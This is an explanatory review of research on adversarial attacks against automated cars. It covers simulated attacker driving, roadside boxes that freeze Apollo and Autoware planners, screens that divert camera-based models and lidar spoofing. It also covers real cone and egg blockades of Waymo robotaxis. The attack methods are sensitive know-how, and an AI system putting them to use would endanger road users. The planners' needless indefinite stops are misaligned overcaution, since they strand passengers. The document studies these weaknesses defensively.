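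Song and colleagues turned US safety guidance into seven tasks, or missions, that an automated car should perform. For missions about collisions, Acero calculates a safety margin

m = TTC − τ,

where TTC, the time to collision, is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it, and τ is the time the car needs to stop. When the mission is to follow another car, τ also includes a human reaction time. For missions about staying within an area, the margin is the distance to its edge. Acero tries a range of steering, throttle and brake commands for the attacker, keeps the one that reduces the victim's margin most, and continues from there. After each trial it restarts the scene and replays the earlier commands. Simply moving the cars back would leave camera images from the abandoned trial in the victim's memory.

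Each mission had a bare scene and a second scene with more road users and varied weather, making 14 scenes with 500 tests in each.

| Mission | Software | Failures in bare scene | Failures with more traffic and varied weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | openpilot | 63 | 38 |
| Follow the car ahead safely | openpilot | 40 | 78 |
| Keep out of restricted areas | Autoware | 0 | 0 |
| Respond to stationary obstacles | Autoware | 8 | 6 |
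| Respond to vehicles cutting in | Autoware | 42 | 15 |
| Respond to oncoming vehicles in its path | Autoware | 9 | 13 |
| Respond to pedestrians, cyclists and animals | Autoware | 17 | 12 |

The 341 failures made up 4.9% of the tests, and Song and colleagues sorted them into 28 groups of similar manoeuvres. In 57.8% of the failures, the car running openpilot hit a vehicle other than the attacker's, in 8.5% a pedestrian or cyclist, and in 7% a stationary object. In the rest, it left its lane without hitting anything. An attacker who drove lawfully but without Acero's guidance caused failures about 3.5 times less often, so finding most of the failures took a guided search.

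In the clearest example, openpilot follows the attacker towards a bend at about 36 km/h. The attacker brakes gently, so openpilot slows and closes the gap. The attacker's car then hides the bend from openpilot's camera for about a second. When the attacker speeds up and turns, openpilot continues straight ahead, mounts the pavement and hits a concrete wall.

Song and colleagues point out that a human driver would have seen the bend before the other car hid it, and would have remembered it. Openpilot uses a short history of camera images, so a brief obstruction can hide the bend in all of them. The failure was avoidable, although the camera worked properly throughout.

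Blocked views explained 13 of the 28 groups of manoeuvres. Song and colleagues suggest adding cameras, since one car would find it harder to block several views at once. Another ten groups came from errors in perception or prediction while the view was clear. In one of these, the attacker swerved in front of Autoware as if to change lanes and then passed a stationary police car. Autoware transferred the attacker's predicted path to the police car, expected the police car to turn out of the way, and drove into it. Without the attacker, Autoware had stopped correctly.

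The other five groups were planning errors, all in Autoware. One came from a default setting of zero, which switched off the step that slows the car for an obstacle. When the researchers changed the setting and repeated the manoeuvre, Autoware avoided the crash.

### Why Acero's crashes may be hard to repeat

The manoeuvres were quite fragile. Song and colleagues replayed one from each group in 14 kinds of weather, and on average it worked in 37% of them against openpilot and 23% against Autoware. When they added random errors of up to 5% to the attacker's commands, to imitate a human driver, about a quarter of the replays still succeeded. Song and colleagues conclude that a person could carry out these attacks. This is true, but most attempts would fail, and each failure might alert the victim's passengers or operator.

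The simulated cars had no automatic emergency braking, a separate system on many real cars that might have prevented some of the collisions. Song and colleagues reply that official tests of emergency braking cover only forward collisions, and that a sudden stop can cause a rear-end collision. Openpilot also ran without the human supervisor it is designed for, although a supervisor might have little time to react if the car went straight instead of following a bend.

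The explanations of individual cases make a good argument that many of the crashes were avoidable. But Song and colleagues did not test a reference driver on the same manoeuvres, so the 341 failures may include some where a careful human would also have failed.

### An empty lane that counts as blocked

A search for crashes will miss a car that stops for no reason. Wan and colleagues built PlanFuzz to find this kind of excessive caution in planning software, and tested it on two versions of Apollo's planner and one of Autoware's. To tell needless stops from sensible ones, they wrote down situations in which any normal driver would continue. For example, if every object near the road is stationary and outside the lane, the car should keep driving. PlanFuzz creates objects that satisfy the condition and reports a flaw if the planner stops the car anyway.

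Apollo's check for whether a lane is wide enough shows how such a flaw arises. The planner starts with the lane's two edges as the boundaries of the free space. If there is an obstacle on either side, it adds a 0.4-metre safety buffer to the obstacle's near edge and moves the boundary on that side inwards if necessary. It then compares the remaining width with the car's width, which is 2.11 metres by default.

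Suppose a lane is 2.9 metres wide and a cardboard box stands just outside each edge. The free width is

2.9 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 2.1 metres,

which is 1 centimetre less than the car needs, so the planner treats the lane as blocked. On a road with a single lane, the car stops and stays there. Yet nothing is in the lane, and a car driving along the middle would pass each box with 39.5 centimetres to spare. Without the boxes, the planner would count all 2.9 metres as free, because it adds no buffer to the lane edges themselves. Wan and colleagues use a 2.7-metre lane, the minimum they cite for urban areas, where the free width falls to 1.9 metres.

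An ordinary automated test would have trouble finding this flaw, because the planner outputs only "go" or "stop" and doesn't show how close it is to stopping. PlanFuzz also examines the comparisons inside the code, so it can detect that a free width of 2.2 metres is closer to causing a stop than one of 2.6, and keep moving the boxes toward the narrower width. Starting from a suitable scene, it found each flaw in an average of 46 seconds. A general-purpose testing tool found none of them in 24 hours.

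PlanFuzz found nine flaws, seven in Apollo and two in Autoware. Eight could keep the car from reaching its destination, usually by stopping it permanently, and the ninth could cause an emergency stop. The researchers gave the planners exact information about every object, so better sensors would not have removed these flaws.

In a simulation with the full Autoware software, the car stopped about 10 metres before two boxes that were well clear of the lane. It was still there half an hour later, and the researchers confirmed from the code that it would never move. Autoware's buffer was 1.2 metres, three times Apollo's. In another simulation, Apollo reached an empty junction with stop signs on every approach. Apollo lets vehicles that arrived earlier go first, and it stayed stopped indefinitely because it counted two bicycles parked off the road as vehicles waiting their turn.

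Wan and colleagues also collected real data by marking out a lane in a car park, putting a box and a rubbish bin beside it, and manually driving a car with a lidar along it. When they ran Autoware on the recordings, it detected both objects correctly but decided to stop in every frame. The flaw therefore occurs with real sensor readings, although Autoware was not controlling the car.

These attacks are much easier to carry out than those that depend on precise driving. Finding the flaw requires the planner's source code or extensive trial and error, but using it may require only a couple of common objects. The attacker doesn't need to match the victim's speed or even be present when the victim arrives.

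Eight of the nine flaws came from deliberate caution, which makes them harder to correct than the ninth, which looked like a programming mistake. A smaller buffer would let the car pass the boxes, but it would leave less room for errors in locating an obstacle's edge. Wan and colleagues suggest varying the buffer with speed, so that a car could slow down and pass closer, as a human driver would.

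It is harder to tell whether commercial robotaxis have similar flaws. Wan and colleagues cite a video of a Waymo car that got stuck for more than ten minutes near traffic cones that did not block its way. They suspect the planner was at fault because the car's display showed the surroundings correctly, but there was no official explanation. The car called for remote help twice, which made matters worse, and staff eventually had to go to the car.

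### Crashes behind the attacker

Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025), in *D4+*, studied an attacker who leads a line of cars and tries to make the followers crash into each other. They simulated three followers on a straight motorway in CARLA, with traffic too dense for anyone to change lanes. Each follower used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Its acceleration was

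a = K_p (g − d) + K_v (v_ahead − v),

where g is the actual gap, d is the gap it should keep, v_ahead and v are the speeds of the car ahead and the follower, and K_p and K_v set how strongly it reacts. When the road ahead was clear, the follower returned to a target speed.

The attacker controlled only its throttle and brake. An attack succeeded if two followers collided and the attacker kept a safe distance from the car behind it. The researchers first gave the attacker fixed patterns of braking and accelerating, which produced 778 successful attacks. They then used two search methods to generate the whole pattern. The more effective method found 1,594 successful attacks on cars starting from rest and 1,840 on cars already at a steady speed. These totals depend on how many attempts the researchers made.

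In a typical attack, the attacker pulls away, the followers accelerate towards their target speed, and the attacker then brakes hard. The car directly behind can respond immediately, but the next car reacts only when the first follower slows down, and may by then have too little room. In the attacks with fixed patterns, the average difference in speed at impact was between about 6 and 9 km/h, depending on the pattern and search method, and the largest was 25 km/h.

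The attacker's success depended heavily on the gap between cars. When the cars kept only 2 to 4 metres apart, the first follower often hit the attacker, which counted as a failed attack. Attackers succeeded most often at gaps of 5 to 9 metres. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues report that followers set to keep at least 14 metres avoided every collision, and they recommend a gap of at least 11 metres. But they found that higher speeds let attackers succeed at longer gaps, and they suggest controllers that increase the gap with speed.

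All of these gaps are extremely short. At 20 m/s, the lowest speed tested, a car covers 7 metres in about a third of a second and 14 metres in 0.7 seconds. The RSS example gave a safe gap of about 40 metres at that speed. The crashes were avoidable, since a competent driver would have chosen a longer gap long before the attacker braked. The study is good evidence against using a short fixed gap, but weak evidence that cars with sensible gaps are vulnerable.

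Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues set up the cruise controller themselves and leave tests of Apollo and Autoware to future work. Their attacker could also brake fully, which Acero does not allow, and a driver who repeatedly braked that hard on a motorway might have trouble denying intent. The researchers argue that automation still helps the attacker, who can reuse a manoeuvre against any car with the same controller and check in advance that the car behind will stop in time. A human driver behind is much less predictable and might hit the attacker.

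### Newer software and a real car

Song and colleagues reported their results to the developers of openpilot and Autoware and sent a technical report to 11 other companies, including Waymo, and to industry groups and policymakers. They mention no replies in their account. The other three teams published their code, which lets developers repeat the tests but does not show that any did.

The software in these studies is now several years old. Wan and colleagues confirmed that the flaws they found in Apollo were still present in version 6.0, the latest when they wrote in 2022. They could reasonably say then that the industry's planners generally followed programmed rules. An end-to-end model has no explicit 0.4-metre buffer, so a developer could not find or correct the same flaw in a line of code. Wan and colleagues suggest that PlanFuzz could instead use the model's gradients, which measure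 how small changes in the input affect the output.

The end-to-end models UniAD and VAD performed badly against adversarial traffic in simulations by Geng and colleagues, so newer designs are not obviously safer.

Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, installed three learned models on an Audi Q8 running software based on Autoware and drove it through three junctions. Each model received 97 numbers describing the car's own motion, its lane and the ten nearest road users, and predicted the path the car should take. The models ran on live data but did not control the car.

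With accurate data, all three had average errors below 0.08 metres. The researchers then changed each of the 97 numbers by at most 0.05 in its own unit. An attack that made a single adjustment added between 1.8 and 2.9 metres to the error at the end of the predicted path. An attack that refined the changes over ten steps added about 8 metres at most. One of the models was a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models. It did slightly better than a simpler network in some tests but was still highly vulnerable. Models that were almost equally accurate in normal conditions again differed in how badly they failed under attack.

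This attack altered data inside the car's computer, including the car's own measured speed and the entries that indicate whether a neighbouring vehicle exists. The results therefore show how sensitive the models are to small changes in their input, but not whether another driver could cause similar errors by moving differently. Mohan and colleagues could test that with much the same equipment by having a second car drive a misleading path nearby while the models ran. A false prediction would not endanger anyone, because the predictions do not steer the Audi.

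## What sensors can and cannot prevent

When a self-driving car misjudges another road user, better sensors can correct only the part of the mistake that comes from measurement. In the earlier notation, X stands for the true recent states of nearby road users and M_pred for the prediction step. Let X̂ be the vehicle's estimate of X, and let Y* be the paths that the road users go on to take. The error in the forecast then has two parts:

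M_pred(X̂) − Y* = [M_pred(X̂) − M_pred(X)] + [M_pred(X) − Y*].

The first bracket comes from mismeasurement and disappears when X̂ equals X. The second bracket doesn't contain X̂, so it remains even with perfect measurements.

An attacker can exploit either the estimate X̂ or the forecast based on it. False lidar signals, printed patterns and screens make X̂ wrong. A lorry that blocks the view leaves X̂ accurate but incomplete. With the drifting car on the motorway, X̂ is complete and correct, but the forecast is still wrong. Extra sensors help most when X̂ is wrong and help partly when something is hidden, but they don't help when X̂ is already complete and correct. An end-to-end model may have no explicit X̂, but its mistakes can come from the same three sources.

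### Cardboard beside a parked car

In the cardboard experiment by Lou and colleagues, a small measurement error led to a large forecast error. The victim's software located objects by lidar alone. With extra objects nearby, it still detected the parked car but typically misplaced it by up to a metre, and sometimes reversed its heading.

The two prediction models in the study relied heavily on the latest of the five positions they received. With accurate data, the parked car's predicted path stayed an average of 6.3 metres from the victim's planned path. For one model, AgentFormer, altering the oldest position reduced that distance only to 5.9 metres, while altering the latest reduced it to 3.9. For the other, Trajectron++, altering the latest position reduced it to 2.7 metres.

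Lou and colleagues therefore aimed the attack at a single point on the road, so it would depend less on the victim's speed. They first searched for the false position and heading that would bring the two paths closest together over a range of speeds. They then looked for places where objects would produce roughly that error.

On 100 recorded street scenes, the attack made the parked car's predicted path cross the victim's planned path in 63% of cases. The researchers call this the collision rate, although no cars collided. A more limited search made the paths cross in about 40% of cases, but it substantially changed the victim's plan in more than half, making it brake, speed up or change lane. The crossing rate is therefore a poor measure of how often the victim would drive differently.

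For the physical test, the researchers drove a car with a lidar past a parked car at about 5 or 10 km/h. They ran the driving software on the recordings afterwards, so the braking was only a change in the software's plan. They counted a trial as successful if the plan shifted by more than a metre.

| Placement of the cardboard | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| Chosen by the full method | 18 of 20 |
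| Chosen by a simpler search | 6 of 10 |
| Random | 0 of 10 |

The attack was less reliable when conditions changed. It succeeded in one of five trials when the cardboard was moved 30 centimetres, and in five of ten when the victim's path was shifted a metre to either side. The effect also fades once the victim has passed the chosen point. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary objects can cause a false forecast through real lidar readings, but the speeds were so low that it provides little evidence about the danger on a main road.

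Other sensors would probably have helped here. A camera would have shown an ordinary parked car, and a radar should have shown that it was standing still. Lou and colleagues suggest that an attacker could choose objects whose shape misleads the lidar and whose surface misleads the camera, but they did not test this.

### A screen on the car in front

*Beyond Crash* describes JackZebra, a system that uses a screen on the back of one car to divert the camera-based vehicle behind it. The researchers prepared patterns for the screen that each made the victim's driving model steer by a different amount. During the attack, a rear-facing camera tracks the victim, and the system chooses patterns that keep the victim on the attacker's route. If the victim starts to return to its own route, the system changes the pattern to counter the turn. At a red light, the system turns the pattern off so that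 the victim stops normally.

The simulated victims had a front camera, satellite positioning, motion sensors and a speedometer, but no lidar. The researchers took 13 ordinary routes and planned three diversions from each, with one, two or three junctions. An attack counted as a success if the victim arrived within a few metres of the attacker's destination. They tested two driving models: SimLingo, which builds on a model trained on images and language, and TCP, a smaller model that plans a path from camera images.

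| Junctions on the diversion | SimLingo diverted | TCP diverted |
|---|---|---|
| One | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Two | 12 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| Three | 10 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Total | 34 of 39 | 34 of 39 |

The researchers attribute most of the failures to simulator crashes, traffic lights that separated the two cars, and narrow roads. If that is right, the failures are little evidence of how well the models themselves resist the attack. Bad visibility from heavy rain and reflections from a low sun did weaken the attack on one route, in three of 14 combinations of weather and light. The victim followed the whole diversion in the other 11.

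The physical test was much simpler. A small model car, the victim, drove indoors behind another with a phone screen on its back. The victim's instruction was to go straight, and without a pattern its average steering angle stayed within 1.5 degrees of straight ahead. A pattern for turning left produced an average of 20.5 degrees to the left, and patterns for turning right produced averages of 13.1 and 10 degrees to the right in two rooms. The patterns therefore worked through a real screen and camera, but the test did not include a route with junctions or a destination.

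Adding lidar might not have prevented the wrong turn. The lead car and its screen are real objects, so lidar would have detected them correctly. It would also have shown that the road the attacker was drawing the victim onto was clear, so its readings would not have contradicted the turn.

A check against the map and the planned route seems more promising. If the route turns left and the car drives straight on, accurate positioning should reveal the mistake soon after the junction. But the attacked driving models already received navigation information, and the patterns still misdirected them. The check would therefore have to be separate from the driving model and able to overrule it. If its only response were to stop the car, the attacker could still choose roughly where that happened. *Beyond Crash* recommends cross-checks between cameras, maps, satellite positioning and motion sensors,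 but does not test them.

### When the model is wrong but the car drives normally

There is some evidence that a separate route check can work. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on three programs from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition for software that drives in the CARLA simulator. The researchers placed printed-style patterns in the simulated street to make the programs stop or steer wrongly. The attacker knew the details of the model that processed the camera images but could not alter any other part of the program.

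The stopping patterns worked on all three programs, TCP, NEAT and Rails. The steering patterns changed the paths that the models in TCP and NEAT proposed, but the cars stayed in their lanes. Both programs compare the proposed path with the next navigation point and steer towards that point if the directions differ too much. When Wong and colleagues switched this rule off in TCP, the pattern pushed the car out of its lane. In NEAT, the pattern still failed, probably because the controller that converts the path into steering reduced its effect.

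The researchers also replaced the models' output with a constant left turn, which is a stronger attack than any pattern. The cars still kept to their lanes when the rules were switched on. The researchers calculate that the rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

It is unclear why JackZebra could divert TCP when these patterns could not. JackZebra's screen stays in front of the victim and changes in response to its steering, whereas Wong and colleagues used fixed patterns at two locations. The two teams also used different versions of TCP, so the rule may have worked differently. Running JackZebra against one version with and without the rule would show how much protection the rule gives.

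The route check did not block the stopping patterns because a navigation point indicates which way to go, not whether the road is clear. A car that stops for a pedestrian is still on its route, so a route check gives no grounds for overruling the brakes. Countering an over-caution attack requires a different check, such as a second sensor showing that nothing is in the way. That sensor would have to be reliable, because releasing the brakes wrongly is more dangerous than stopping unnecessarily.

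*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) cites earlier work by Wang and colleagues, which also found that an attack can fool a component without changing how the vehicle drives. Attacks that made an object detector miss its target more than 70% of the time could still fail to affect the complete system. This is plausible because tracking software can keep following an object through a few missed detections, and the car may get a correct reading before it has to act.

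Nguyen and colleagues found no such protection in their own experiments. They projected false lane lines in front of a small wheeled robot and ran ten trials of 13 seconds, with the projector off for the first five seconds. The false lines changed the robot's steering by an average of 0.27. Overwriting the steering command inside the robot changed it by 0.72 on the same scale. The robot had a single camera, and its steering followed the output of one neural network almost directly. Unlike TCP and NEAT, it had no route rule that could correct the network's mistake.

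These results probably differ because of what lies between the misled component and the wheels. Testing a detector or prediction model alone can therefore overstate the danger to a well-protected vehicle. It can also understate the danger, since in one case studied by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, a forecast error of little more than a metre caused hard braking.

### Combining several sensors

Sensor fusion combines readings from different sensors into one estimate. Its benefit depends on the rule for settling disagreements between them. Suppose an attacker can fool the camera in 10% of attempts and the lidar in 10%, independently. If the vehicle brakes only when both sensors detect an obstacle, the attacker can make it brake for a false obstacle in 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of attempts. But the attacker can hide a real obstacle by fooling either sensor, and so succeeds in 1 − 0.9², or 19%, of attempts.

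If the vehicle instead brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, the rate of hidden obstacles falls from 19% to 1%, and the rate of false ones rises from 1% to 19%. Real systems use more flexible rules and weigh readings by how reliable they seem, but there is still a tradeoff between stopping too often and missing obstacles.

*You Can't See Me* (2023) describes an attack that uses lasers to remove real obstacles from lidar data by exploiting the way lidar systems automatically filter their readings. In tests with a moving vehicle, it removed 90% of an obstacle's lidar points in 92.7% of attempts. The researchers also tested the attack on three fusion models and simulated its effect on driving decisions. A camera might still detect the obstacle, so the 92.7% figure doesn't measure how often a car would miss the obstacle or crash.

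The example with two sensors also assumes that they fail independently, but an attacker can try to make them fail together. *Beyond Crash* cites earlier research in which physical objects caused matching errors in camera and lidar data, and other research in which attackers shaped false lidar signals to agree with the camera. Against such attacks, the chance of fooling both sensors could be much higher than 1%. Fooling both is still harder than fooling one, so fusion helps against these attacks even though it may not stop them.

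Fusion can also fail when an attacker disturbs only one type of sensor. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two simulated driving programs, Transfuser and Interfuser, that both use cameras and lidar. The attacks distorted the camera images but not the lidar readings. One distortion imitated the blur that sound waves can cause by disturbing a camera's image stabiliser. The table gives the programs' driving scores. Each score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that falls with each crash or traffic violation.

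| Camera images blurred | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th | 18 | 26.1 |
| All | 0.1 | 1.5 |

Accurate lidar readings did not prevent either program from failing. Both are trained networks that learn how to combine sensor data, and if the cameras nearly always worked during training, that training would have done little to teach them to drive without cameras. A developer who wants lidar as a backup would have to test whether the vehicle can drive, or at least stop safely, when the camera images are useless.

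The scores come from one route of about 1.1 kilometres and are probably not very precise. For example, Interfuser scored 100 in three of nine settings with simulated electromagnetic interference, higher than its 74.2 without an attack. But both programs' scores fell so far under continuous blur that chance probably doesn't explain it.

Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's smaller losses to a safety controller that restricts its actions. The controller also made Interfuser drive slowly and stop unnecessarily, and it ran out of time on the route even when it wasn't under attack.

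None of these tests used a commercial robotaxi. Wong and colleagues say that, to the best of their knowledge, no deployed vehicle uses the programs they attacked. A robotaxi with cameras, lidar, radar, a detailed map and a separate safety check may well resist patterns that defeat a camera-only model, but the Transfuser results are a reason not to assume that it will based on its sensors alone.

### Things the sensors cannot reach

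A blocked view limits cameras and lidar in the same way, because both need a clear line of sight. Adding a lidar beside a camera does little if the same lorry stands in front of both. Adding a sensor in a different position can help. For a single sensor, a car of width w at distance d hides a strip of width wD/d at a greater distance D. For two sensors a distance b apart, placed evenly on either side of the centre line, the strip hidden from both is

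h = wD/d − b(D/d − 1),

or nothing if the result is negative.

A car 1.8 metres wide and 10 metres ahead of a single sensor in the middle of the victim's car hides a strip 9 metres wide at a distance of 50 metres. With two sensors 1.6 metres apart, the strip hidden from both shrinks to 2.6 metres. If the attacker uses a lorry 2.5 metres wide, that strip is 6.1 metres wide. Extra cameras would therefore make Acero's hidden-bend manoeuvre harder but not impossible, because an attacker can respond by using a larger vehicle or driving closer to the victim.

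Stored information can fill in some of what the sensors still cannot see. A detailed map would have contained the bend that openpilot missed, and a longer memory of camera images might have preserved it. Neither can show a pedestrian who walked behind the lorry after it blocked the view. Vehicles could also exchange radio messages about what their sensors detect, so a car with a clear view could warn the one behind the lorry. This works only if another equipped vehicle is nearby and its messages are true. The vehicle in the best position to report is often the one directly ahead, which in this kind of attack belongs to the attacker.

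If the car has no information about a hidden area, the software can assume that someone may be there and slow down. RSS requires this caution where the view is restricted, and a competent driver would do the same. But an attacker can then easily delay the car by driving or parking where they block its view. Better-placed sensors shrink the hidden area, which reduces both this delay and the risk of a crash.

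### Accurate measurements and a wrong response

More accurate sensors would not help against the drifting car, or against the boxes that stopped the planners that Wan and colleagues tested, because in both cases the software already had accurate positions. The masking experiment with simulated robots is even stronger evidence, because the victim did better against the adversary when it could no longer see it.

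Sensors that capture a new kind of information might help where more precise ones do not. A camera that could read a driver's gaze or the angle of the front wheels might distinguish an absent-minded drift from the start of a lane change. Such cues would probably improve predictions of what ordinary drivers will do, but an adversary can fake them by looking over a shoulder or switching on an indicator without changing lane.

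A human driver who has seen the same car drift three times without leaving its lane would probably stop braking for it. Software that remembered minutes instead of seconds could similarly lower its estimate of the chance that this particular car will change lanes. It would have to do so cautiously, because the adversary could drift harmlessly several times and then move over.

The table compares the main options. The entries on radar and vehicle-to-vehicle messages, and most of those on hidden objects, are inferred from how these technologies work rather than from attack tests.

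| Source of information | False estimate of the scene | Part of the scene hidden | Accurate estimate, wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Can expose false lidar objects, but patterns and screens can mislead it | Helps if it has a clear line of sight | Records the misleading movement correctly |
| Lidar | Can expose false objects in a camera image, but lasers and placed objects can mislead it | Helps if it has a clear line of sight | Measures the misleading movement more precisely |
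| Radar | Should show that a parked car is stationary | Probably helps little | Measures the misleading speed correctly |
| Sensor fusion | Helps if the software cross-checks the sensors and can cope when one fails | Helps if the sensors are in different places | Does not help if all the sensors are right |
| Memory of earlier frames | Can reveal impossible changes, but may miss plausible ones | Helps if the object was visible earlier | May help if the same car repeats a trick |
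| Vehicle-to-vehicle messages | Could contradict a false object, but may themselves be false | Could help a great deal if the sender is honest and has a clear view | Does not help if the adversary lies about its intentions |

Lou and colleagues provide some evidence on whether using earlier frames helps software detect attacks. One existing method checks whether an object's size and movement over time fit the type of object it appears to be. It flagged only 4 of 400 cardboard attacks, because the parked car still looked like a car. A second method checked for changes of heading that no real car could make, and flagged 178. Earlier frames therefore helped mainly when the software checked them against a physical limit that the false estimate broke.

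### What extra information costs

Developers have good reasons to give a driving policy more information. Among the open-source programs that Wong and colleagues list from the CARLA Leaderboard between 2019 and 2023, the later ones increasingly use lidar as well as cameras. In ordinary traffic, a car that tracks its neighbours' small movements can respond to a lane change earlier. But an adversary can also use a small movement to influence such a car. Trajectron++, the model with the richest inputs in the tests by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, was the most accurate in normal traffic but not always the most accurate under attack.

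Even a protective input can create a new weakness. If an attacker could falsify the car's satellite position, the navigation rule in TCP and NEAT might turn the car the wrong way even though the camera model was right. Wong and colleagues cite earlier research in which such rules caused driving errors without an attacker. If the rule instead slowed the car and triggered a second check, a false position would be less dangerous, but an attacker could more easily use it to cause delays.

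A rough comparison is possible with the earlier measure of A adversaries per million miles. Suppose an extra input prevents B failures per million miles in ordinary traffic and raises each adversary's chance of causing a failure by p. Its net benefit is

B − A × p

failures prevented per million miles, if the failures are equally serious. An input that prevents five ordinary failures and raises p by 0.5 is worth having as long as the car meets fewer than ten adversaries per million miles. For cameras and lidar, B is presumably so large that removing either would be a mistake. For a finer measurement of how neighbouring cars wobble within their lanes, it may not be.

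Developers can also reduce p without discarding the input, by limiting how far one road user's small movements can change the car's plan when nothing else suggests danger. The limit must still let the car respond in an emergency, when a small movement may be the only warning. Developers also cannot treat A as fixed, because more people are likely to try a trick once they have seen it work.

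## What people have done to robotaxis on the street

In July 2023, the activist group Safe Street Rebel posted a video showing how to stop a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. The group opposed the expansion of Waymo and Cruise in San Francisco (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*). Waymo called the protest vandalism and said it would call the police on anyone who interfered with its cars. The trick doesn't require a copy of the car's software or a simulator, and anyone who had seen the video could repeat it.

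News accounts give two explanations for why a traffic cone stops a robotaxi. Cuthbertson, in *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs*, writes that the car treats the cone as an active construction hazard that it cannot pass. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, says at one point that cars treat cones as no-go zones and at another that the cones block their cameras. If the car recognises a real cone and wrongly decides that it cannot pass, the fault is in its planning, as with the roadside boxes that PlanFuzz used to stop Apollo. If the cone is blocking a camera, stopping is sensible. Both explanations could apply to a cone on the bonnet, but a cone standing on the road does not block the cameras.

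People have kept using cones against robotaxis. During a standoff in central Austin, someone put a cone in front of a Waymo, according to Motor1. In 2025, San Francisco prosecutors alleged that a man had dived onto a Waymo's bonnet and put a cone on its sensors (CBS News, *Man charged with vandalizing multiple Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco*).

### About thirty blockades in Denver

Waymo began carrying passengers in Denver in September 2026, with more than 100 vehicles. A Waymo investigator later told a detective that the company had recorded about 30 incidents in which the same man trapped its cars and threw eggs at them, according to Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos*. He would stop a Toyota Corolla in front of a Waymo, take cones from the boot and set them around the Waymo. Sometimes he drove off and left the cones. His motive is unknown, though the Corolla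 belongs to a fleet that leases cars to Lyft drivers, who compete with Waymo.

A human driver would also have stopped for the Corolla, so the first part of the delay was not an avoidable failure. But the driver could have moved the cones by hand or nudged them aside with the bumper. Once the Corolla had gone, a competent driver would have left within a minute or so, and any longer wait was an avoidable failure by the robotaxi.

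One man can make attacks common in a city with a small fleet. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week. Westword reports that each of the company's recalls in the summer of 2026 covered about 3,800 vehicles. Together, these figures imply an average of a little over 1,000 miles per car per week. If 100 Denver cars drove the average distance, they covered about 840,000 miles in eight weeks, and 30 blockades come to roughly 36 per million miles. The true figure could easily be half or double that. The estimate is for A × p, the rate of successful attacks, because Waymo's count probably leaves out failed attempts to box in a car.

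Published accounts differ on how much the eggs cost Waymo. Tangermann gives roughly $2,000 for all the incidents, and Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026) also gives about $2,000 for cleaning, with no permanent damage. Cuthbertson gives between $800 and $2,000 per vehicle, which would come to at least $24,000 for 30 cars. A total of $2,000 would be only about $67 per car, which seems low, since Waymo took the cars out of service for professional cleaning. Waymo reported only seven of the incidents to the police, and the smaller total may cover just those seven cars, at about $286 each, a more ordinary price for such work, but none of the writers says so.

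The amount matters because the prosecutors' first decision depended on whether there was damage. A deputy district attorney called the eggings a civil matter, and the office's spokesman, Matt Jablow, said that without damage the office did not believe anyone had committed a crime. Jablow later said that the office was collecting evidence of possible damage and would work with the City Attorney to find a legal way to stop the man. Head Topics' *Denver Vigilante Targets Waymo Robotaxis With Eggs And Cones*, a summary of a Daily Mail story, reports that a former US attorney for Colorado thought the cleaning costs probably amounted to criminal mischief. As of 3 December, according to Stumpf, it was still unclear whether the police could charge the man.

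Colorado also has a law against throwing things at vehicles, but the penalties are light. The Colorado Code's *Throwing Missiles at Vehicles* (2021) prints two versions of the rule, one that makes the act a petty offence and one that makes it only a civil infraction, and the state may have changed it since. In San Francisco, the man accused of the 2025 attacks faced three counts of vandalism causing more than $400 of damage and one count of vandalism causing less. Prosecutors in both cities based the charges on how badly the car was damaged. Someone who used only cones would do no damage, although laws against obstructing traffic might still apply.

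### Six minutes in a locked car

Doug Fulop and two other passengers were crossing San Francisco at night in January 2026 when a man walked in front of their Waymo, turned back and began screaming at them. According to Griffith in The New York Times, the man punched the windows, tried to lift the car and said he wanted to kill the passengers for giving money to a robot. The car did not move, and the passengers called 911 and Waymo's support line. Waymo's staff said the company would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby, and that the passengers would be all right with the doors locked. The software does not let riders take the wheel. After about six minutes, bystanders who had begun cheering the man on distracted him, and he stepped far enough away for the car to drive off. A police report supported Fulop's account.

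Waymo replied that its support team had stayed on the phone throughout and that such events were rare. They may well be rare, but Waymo made 15 million trips in 2025, so something that happened on one trip in a million would have happened about 15 times.

Griffith writes that a taxi driver would have driven away. The man was moving from window to window, so a careful driver could probably have pulled away slowly at a moment when the road ahead was clear. The car was right to stop when he crossed in front of it, but staying for six minutes looks like an avoidable failure.

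Programming a car to drive away from an attacker would be difficult, because it may drag a man who is gripping its side or run over his foot. SFist asks whether the car should have tried to escape even at the risk of hitting someone. The software would also have to tell an attacker from a person banging on the window to warn of a child behind the car, and confusing the two could kill someone. A remote employee watching through the cameras might judge this better than the software, but Waymo's policy ruled that out as well.

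Other riders who were harassed have thought the car responded correctly. In Los Angeles, five men on e-bikes surrounded a Waymo, banged on its windows and demanded that the passenger, Anders Sorman-Nilsson, open up. They gave up after about five minutes. Sorman-Nilsson told Griffith that he had felt safe, partly because the cameras were recording, and that a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet. In 2024, two men harassed Amina Green by standing in front of her Waymo. She said she felt like "a sitting duck" but still thought Waymo was safer than a ride-hailing service. Fulop stopped using Waymo for a time and said he would avoid it at night unless the policy changed.

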